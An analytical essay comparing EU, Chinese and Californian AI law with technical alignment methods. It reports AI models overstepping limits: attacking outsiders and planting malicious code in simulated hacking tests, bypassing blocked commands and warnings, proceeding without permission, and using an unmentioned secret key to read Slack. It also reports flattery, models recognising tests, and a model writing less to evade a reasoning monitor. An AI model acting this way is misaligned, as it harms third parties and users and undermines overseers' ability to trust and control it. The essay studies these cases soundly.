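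Unlike in the EU or California, authorities in China routinely receive test results before the public can use an ordinary AI product. The EU's AI Office receives such results only from developers of the most capable models. In California, the public can read a developer's own account of its safety measures, while in the EU much of the equivalent material goes only to authorities.

SB 53 also sets much smaller penalties than the AI Act. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could lose at most 0.005% of it for one violation of SB 53, compared with up to 3% under the AI Act. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that quotes the company's own framework, probably deters a company of that size more than the SB 53 penalty does.

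### Political control of content

The main objection to the Chinese design is to the values it enforces. The first group of risks includes harming the national image and inciting the overthrow of the socialist system. Users can also lose access for what they type. The 2024 document called for measures such as suspending service after three illegal or "unhealthy" inputs in a row, or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets providers set the number. CSET concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

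Every government bans some content, and many of the 31 risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, would be uncontroversial in Europe. The Chinese state also accepts responsibility for its choices instead of leaving them to engineers. The objection still holds, because Chinese citizens cannot vote out the people who chose the values, and a company has little prospect of persuading an independent court that an answer about history was lawful. The list also combines a legitimate test for privacy violations with political censorship, and a provider has to pass both.

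The standard sets an exact limit on violations but defines them vaguely, so someone still has to decide whether a remark about a failed government project "harms the national image" before counting it towards the 10% of bad answers allowed. A cautious provider will probably interpret the political categories as broadly as the cap on refusals allows.

European standards bodies could still borrow the technique without the values. They could set a minimum number of test cases for each group of people, require regular updates, or limit two opposite errors at once. For triage software, that might mean capping both the share of missed heart attacks and the share of false alarms. They could also name the organisations and individuals who draft each standard. The Chinese standard does this, listing Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security among its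 drafters, whereas JTC 21 publishes no list of its members. However, the 2025 standard appeared on the committee's website more than two months after its official issue, and CSET sees a recent decline in China's transparency.

### Limits that companies choose for themselves

In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Californian legislator who wrote AB 1405, objected to self-chosen limits: "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." Another weakness of SB 53 is that it makes ambitious promises risky by punishing broken ones.

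Suppose one developer's framework commits it to have outside experts test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, while another's commits it only to "consider" such tests. If each then releases a model that no outsider has tested, the first developer has broken its framework and could pay a penalty, while the second has probably complied. This gives developers a reason to promise less when they revise their frameworks. SB 53 limits the problem by listing subjects that every framework has to address, including the use of outside assessors, but a developer can address a subject without promising much.

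Supporters of SB 53 have two good arguments. The first, which also supports the EU's code of practice, is that nobody yet knows enough to set a good limit for dangerous capabilities. The second is that publication lets researchers and journalists compare the frameworks and expose the weakest. California also requires changes to be public, which makes it harder for a company to quietly relax a threshold before a release.

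Publication is most useful when readers can verify what they read, but outsiders usually cannot repeat a developer's dangerous-capability tests. Legislators could therefore require outside testing for specified risks before release and still let developers choose their thresholds. A developer that promised only to "consider" outside testing would then lose its advantage. The experts recommended compulsory independent testing, whereas SB 813 leaves the decision to each company.

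## Legal requirements compared with technical alignment

The European, Chinese and Californian rules all bind companies. A company that has to keep its chatbot from giving certain answers, or keep an AI agent out of other people's computers, can put filters and permissions around the model. It usually also tries to build the behaviour into the model, using methods researchers call technical alignment. Developers also write requirements for this, and some publish them.

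### How developers specify behaviour

The simplest method relies on human ratings. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. From their choices the developer trains a separate reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The scores should predict the raters' choices:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 82% of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The specification consists of thousands of separate choices by raters, so nobody has to write down a rule, but it also includes the raters' weaknesses. If raters like confident answers, those answers score higher even when they are wrong.

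In 2022 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, added written principles to its training method, and it calls them a constitution. The model drafts an answer, critiques it against one of the principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers. An AI system then replaces the human raters and picks whichever of two answers fits the principles better. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on law and AI behaviour, notes that an early constitution borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. That constitution gave little guidance on what to do when two principles conflict. The 2026 revision is meant to supply that guidance and no longer includes the borrowed texts.

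Many current models write out intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This allows a third method, in which the developer trains a model to apply a written specification step by step. OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, ranks its rules in a "chain of command". Suppose a user asks how to unlock a phone and mentions that it belongs to her former husband. In a good training example, the model identifies the rule on other people's privacy in its intermediate text, then declines to explain the unlocking but offers to help her recover photos from her own account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on its flagship model, describes training on many varied cases like this, so that the model can handle situations that nobody wrote down.

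### A wrong objective, or one the model has not adopted

A developer may state the objective wrongly, or state it correctly and still end up with a model that does not follow it.

OpenAI had the first problem in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days and later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The written objective was correct, since the Model Spec already prohibited flattery, but the numerical objective used in training rewarded something else.

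The second problem is harder to detect because a model can behave as intended in every situation the developer tried but differently in others. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra for it with simulated hacking exercises in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. The model was supposed to attack only the target in the exercise. OpenAI reports that when the instructions did not mention the internet, the model took malicious action against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

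Most of the failures therefore went away once somebody stated the limit clearly, which points to the first problem. But poor instructions do not explain all of them. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, in some runs the model concluded in its intermediate text that an action was out of scope, then took it anyway on the ground that it was harmless or not expressly forbidden. Eastern Eye also reports a higher failure rate from AISI, which found that the model completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people build on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two accounts evidently count different sets of runs.

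Everything in these tests was simulated, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. The intermediate text often raised the possibility that the environment was fake, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected the results.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

GPT-6 Astra had looked like progress. In OpenAI's own tests it stayed within its limits far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
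|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Retrying or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
| Warning or access barrier | Finding another way to do the task | 64% | 19% |
| Very hard hacking task with a planted decoy | Attacking the decoy, which is outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions | An unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| 54,218 replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | An action to which a reasonable user would strongly object | 0.135% | 0.063% |

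OpenAI built the first two tests after training the model, so it could not have trained the model to pass them. The 19% comes mostly from low-stakes situations. In the office tasks, a written policy on when to ask for approval cut Sol's failure rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Clear instructions seem to help more when training has had less effect.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was a step back, and in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled its release, planned for October. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls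 the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

Jain described the balance as difficult. An agent that gives up at every obstacle is useless, but one that never gives up will bypass deliberate barriers. Training that rewards finishing tasks may also reward getting past obstacles, which would be a failure of the first kind. This is a guess, because OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause.

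OpenAI measured the model against a threshold it had set itself, and it needed nobody's approval to release the model or hold it back. A competitor with the same test results could have released its model. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market although it bypassed warnings in 19% of runs, so outsiders cannot tell from the decision what OpenAI's limit is.

### The two approaches row by row

The table sets the AI Act's approach beside training.

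| | Legal requirement | Technical alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | The companies and public bodies that make, sell or use a system | Nobody in law; training changes the model's tendencies |
| Who chose the values? | Elected legislators chose the general goals; standards bodies and companies fill in much of the detail | The developer's staff, with human raters and occasionally members of the public |
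| What form does the rule take? | Published text that people interpret | Written specifications, examples and scores, which training turns into numbers inside the model |
| How does anyone test compliance? | Through documents, inspections and tests; a court can have the last word | Through failure rates in test situations, mostly the developer's own |
| What happens in an unforeseen case? | An authority or a judge interprets the rule, sometimes years later | The model produces some response immediately |
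| How fast can the rule change? | Months to years | Days to months |
| What can a person who suffers harm do? | Complain to an authority, ask for an explanation or sue | Report the output and hope that the developer corrects it |

Legal requirements and technical alignment are less separate than the table suggests, because a law can turn a developer's own document into an obligation. Under California's SB 53, for example, a large developer that breaks its published safety framework can face a penalty. Most of a document like the Model Spec has no such legal backing, so a company that ignores its own rule against flattery mainly risks embarrassment.

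**Compliance.** Even a very low failure rate can matter. At the rate in the first table, about 630 of every million coding tasks done by GPT-6 Astra would contain an action to which a reasonable user would strongly object. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the actions are and who bears the damage, and more testing cannot settle it.

**Unforeseen cases.** In one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, a user asked the model to find out why notifications were arriving twice. The model took a secret access key, which the user had never mentioned, from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. A court judging a human technician who did this would ask what the employer had reasonably authorised, give reasons for its decision, and set a precedent for later cases. The model responded within seconds, and its response set no precedent. OpenAI's monitor did flag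 the action, though that monitor is also an AI model.

**Speed.** According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the Council adopted it in July 2026, which is quick for a European law, but OpenAI withdrew its flattering model in days. A developer can loosen a rule just as quickly, whereas a government would have to get an amendment through Parliament. Changing the text of a specification does not change models the developer has already trained.

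Training makes harm less likely but provides no remedy to a person who is harmed. The European Union states in the preamble to the Omnibus that the new ban on intimate images does not affect remedies under national law, including those that protect a person's image, privacy and dignity.

### One rule as law and as training

That ban covers realistic intimate images of an identifiable person made without consent. To make an image generator follow this rule, a developer would first write it into the specification. It would then collect requests the model should refuse, such as undressing a colleague in a holiday photo, and requests it should accept, such as drawing a swimwear design on a mannequin. After training, the developer would test the model on new requests, including disguised ones, and count the banned images it produces and the harmless requests it refuses.

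Suppose the generator receives a million requests a day, and 500 of them seek a banned image. The figures are invented:

| | Requests per day |
|---|---|
| Seeking a banned image | 500 |
| Not refused by the model, if training stops 98% | 10 |
| Not caught by a filter on the output, if it stops 90% of the rest | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused by mistake, at a rate of 0.5% | About 5,000 |

The share of requests that the filter is assumed to catch is optimistic, because a request worded cleverly enough to get past the model's training may get past the filter too. The developer could train the model to refuse more requests, but it would then also refuse more requests from swimwear designers.

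Training alone cannot settle what the rule requires. Someone has to decide whether a system that generates one banned image a day complies, and the developer has a stake in that decision. The law gives the decision to an authority and ultimately to the courts.

Consent is a second gap. The model receives only a photo and some text, and a user can type that the colleague has agreed whether or not she has. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, a company that sells a system intended for making intimate images should distribute it in a way that lets the company reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. That check has to happen outside the model. So does the check for doctors, who may use such a system in exceptional cases for diagnosis or treatment when a patient cannot consent, for instance because she is unconscious. A model that always refused would prevent this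 permitted use, while one that believed everyone who claimed to be a doctor would leave other people unprotected. The provider can solve this by selling a separate version to hospitals.

The law also applies to people whom alignment does nothing to stop. The makers of "nudification" apps want their models to produce the images, and the methods that teach a model to refuse can also teach it to comply. Users can retrain a model they have downloaded. The ban covers the makers of such apps and deployers that use a system for this purpose, including by circumventing its safeguards. The Act does not count people as deployers if their use is purely personal and non-professional, but they may still break other laws, including criminal law, by making such images.

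The law also depends on training, because an authority can usually fine a provider or order it to stop only after the picture exists and other people have seen it. Safeguards count as adequate if they align with the state of the art, so when one developer finds a better way to train models to refuse, its competitors can face a stricter legal standard.

### Incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have long studied instructions that do not cover every case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a model's training objective with a contract that has gaps because nobody can foresee everything. In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and somebody puts a vase in its path. The reward does not account for the vase, so the robot has no reason to avoid it and knocks it over.

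A worker on the same terms would walk around the vase. Her contract does not mention vases either, but she knows her employer would object if she broke it, and law and custom supply the missing term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that developers should not expect to write complete objectives, and they propose research on systems that can fill the gaps from the same outside sources people use.

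The argument fits the tests of GPT-6 Astra well. The instructions that did not mention the internet were an incomplete contract, and a conscientious employee would not have treated the silence as permission to attack strangers. The argument also explains why adding a sentence to the instructions helped so much, and why this cannot be the whole solution, since the person who writes the next instruction will forget something else.

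The AI Act is also incomplete, because words such as "appropriate" leave gaps that standards bodies, authorities and courts fill over time. These institutions exist for the law, but a developer has to imitate them when training a model.

### Law as a target for training

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) argues that developers should use law as a source of values and of methods for filling gaps. Legal standards such as the duty to act loyally in a client's interest are vague, but courts have applied them to thousands of situations. In a later experiment, Nay tested language models on questions about such duties drawn from American court opinions. The best OpenAI model at the time answered 78% correctly, compared with 27% for a model from 2020.

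A model that knows the law well enough to pass a law exam may still help a user commit fraud. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) therefore proposes that developers design agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users order them to. A human accomplice may hesitate out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent that obeys every order would have neither reason to hesitate, so a criminal or corrupt official could rely on it. The paper also suggests that the law could impose duties on AI agents directly, without giving them rights, whereas the AI Act imposes duties only on people and organisations.

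Kolt and colleagues bring these ideas together under the name "legal alignment" and distinguish three ways of using law:

- as content, so that an agent selling a product does not make claims that would be fraudulent if a salesperson made them
- as a method of interpretation, so that a model applies an unclear principle in the way that judges apply an unclear statute
- as a structure, for example by borrowing the rules on what an employee may do in an employer's name

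The last of these suits AI agents particularly well. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, sometimes requires them to ask when instructions are unclear. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra asked the user for permission in 81% of cases but sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages. An employee who asked to spend company money and got an out-of-office reply would not have permission, and a developer could use that rule to generate training examples.

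Kolt and colleagues point out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act refer to models engaging in conduct that would be a crime, such as extortion or theft, if a human committed it. But these laws place the duty on the developer.

Legal alignment also requires deciding which law applies. Suppose a firm in Texas uses an agent on a server in Ireland to hire people in Spain. The agent's developer might choose the law of any of the three places, and the choice would matter to the applicants mainly because of Spanish employment law. Kolt and colleagues suggest that models could look up the applicable rules in regularly updated databases, but say researchers still need to test whether models choose the right country's law. Some legal concepts are also hard to apply to models. Many crimes require intent, for example, and it is unclear what would count as intent in a model.

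A further objection is that not all law deserves obedience. An agent that followed local law everywhere would help enforce political censorship in China, where the tests for chatbots already require such censorship. Kolt and colleagues rest their case on laws that come from legitimate, democratic institutions. This answers the objection, but somebody must then decide which institutions are legitimate, and in practice that would often be the developer. They present the law as a lower bound on good behaviour, which is more defensible than treating it as a complete standard, because some harmful behaviour, such as flattering a user into a bad decision, is usually legal.

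### Scoring models against the AI Act

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure how well models fit a particular law. It turns the principles of the AI Act into 18 technical requirements, matches them with 27 existing benchmarks, and scores 12 language models from 0 to 1. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 0.89. On individual requirements, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.46 for avoiding discriminatory output, and Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.42 for resisting prompts that try to hijack it.

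All these models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The method still matters because it replaces "appropriate robustness" with a test that a laboratory can repeat. Its main weakness is that the Act sets no pass mark, so nobody can say whether a score of 0.46 is a breach. An average can also hide one bad score, as in the Chinese tests, even though good cybersecurity does not excuse discrimination.

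The benchmarks also test a model on its own, whereas most of the Act's technical requirements apply to high-risk systems. A model that writes no offensive sentences might still rank job applicants unfairly once a firm has built it into a CV-screening tool. Benchmarks cannot cover duties such as quality management, which an assessor has to check by examining the company.

Two later projects are closer to what an authority would want to know:

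- *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent an ordinary task that it can carry out legally or illegally, and compares its actions with a checklist that cites EU legislation.
- *AIReg-Bench* (Marino and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can judge compliance. It uses 120 invented excerpts from technical documentation, which legal experts have marked for breaches of the AI Act.

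A model that did well on the second benchmark could help an understaffed authority decide which technical files to read first. A provider could use the same model to revise its file until the model flagged no problems, so the authority would still have to test some products. Kolt and colleagues describe the existing benchmarks as narrow and the field as young. They recommend that experts also review results by hand, because developers have an incentive to train models to score well on benchmarks.

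### Can the law reach what a model has learned?

One critique of regulating AI by law is that a statute can require documents and tests but cannot change the tendencies a model acquired in training. If those tendencies are wrong, a company may comply with every article and still sell a dangerous product. The intermediate text a model writes before answering reveals some of these tendencies, but it is becoming less reliable for this purpose. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessors. Telling the model that a monitor was reading its intermediate text could make it write less, and it occasionally escaped detection as a result.

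The law can regulate AI models without reaching their goals directly. Regulators don't need to know what factory managers intend, because the law holds companies responsible for results and bars them from selling products they cannot show to be safe. Nannini and colleagues apply this reasoning to agents whose behaviour changes during use. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if nobody can trace those changes. On their reading, the law keeps models that nobody understands off the market for high-risk uses.

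The answer works only if authorities enforce it, and only for uses that the law covers. A public limit on how opaque a model may become would strengthen it. OpenAI states that it will not accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways of showing that a model is aligned, but it sets that limit itself. Legislators could require every developer of the most capable models to publish such a limit and to stop when a model exceeds it.

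### Tests that a model can recognise

A measure used as a target tends to stop measuring what people care about. A company can write easy test questions, and a model can respond differently when the situation resembles a test. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, raised the concern that GPT-6 Astra might appear well behaved only to pass its tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model's intermediate text referred to being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests gave no substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

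OpenAI's reply is partly convincing. It compared the two models again on its replayed coding tasks, using only cases where neither model's intermediate text mentioned a test, and GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. The replays were also fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the original out of a pair, it mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. But the comparison only removes cases in which the model wrote down that it might be in a test, and GPT-6 Astra has more control over its intermediate text than earlier models did.

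Laws have some defences against gaming that benchmarks lack. Inspectors can buy a product under a false name and test it in normal use, and companies must report serious incidents regardless of their test scores. Open wording such as "appropriate" also helps, because it gives developers no fixed score to train a model towards. A fixed pass mark is clearer but easier to game, as under the Chinese rules, which let providers write their own test questions. A good legal test would therefore combine published measures with cases that the provider has not seen.

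### Who may choose the values

Developers have no mandate from voters to decide how a system that millions of people use should talk about religion, or when it should refuse to help. Kolt and colleagues criticise key choices as opaque and lacking public input. They add that guidance on a principle as contested as "uphold fairness" amounts to a few short scenarios. Outsiders also cannot assume that models follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own guidelines, using the developers' models as judges, and found gaps of up to 20%.

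Companies can reply that somebody has to choose, since a model with no specification still has tendencies from its data and raters. A published specification is also easier to criticise than thousands of unpublished ratings. Some developers have tried to involve the public. Kolt and colleagues cite projects that drew principles from public deliberation, but these remain exceptions.

Moving every choice about AI behaviour into law would not make all of those choices democratic. In Europe, standards committees would decide much of the detail, and their members are unelected, as AI developers are. In China, the state chooses the values and companies train their models to express them. Few people would want a parliament to decide details such as how cheerful a chatbot should be.

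A better way to divide decisions between developers and legislators is by who bears the consequences. A user who dislikes a chatbot's tone can switch to another chatbot, so developers can reasonably decide on tone if they publish their decisions. A woman whose colleague uses an AI system to make an intimate picture of her did not choose that system and cannot avoid the harm by switching to another. The same is true of the owner of a website that an AI agent attacks. Legislators have the best claim to make the rules that protect such people, and developers should train their models to follow those rules.
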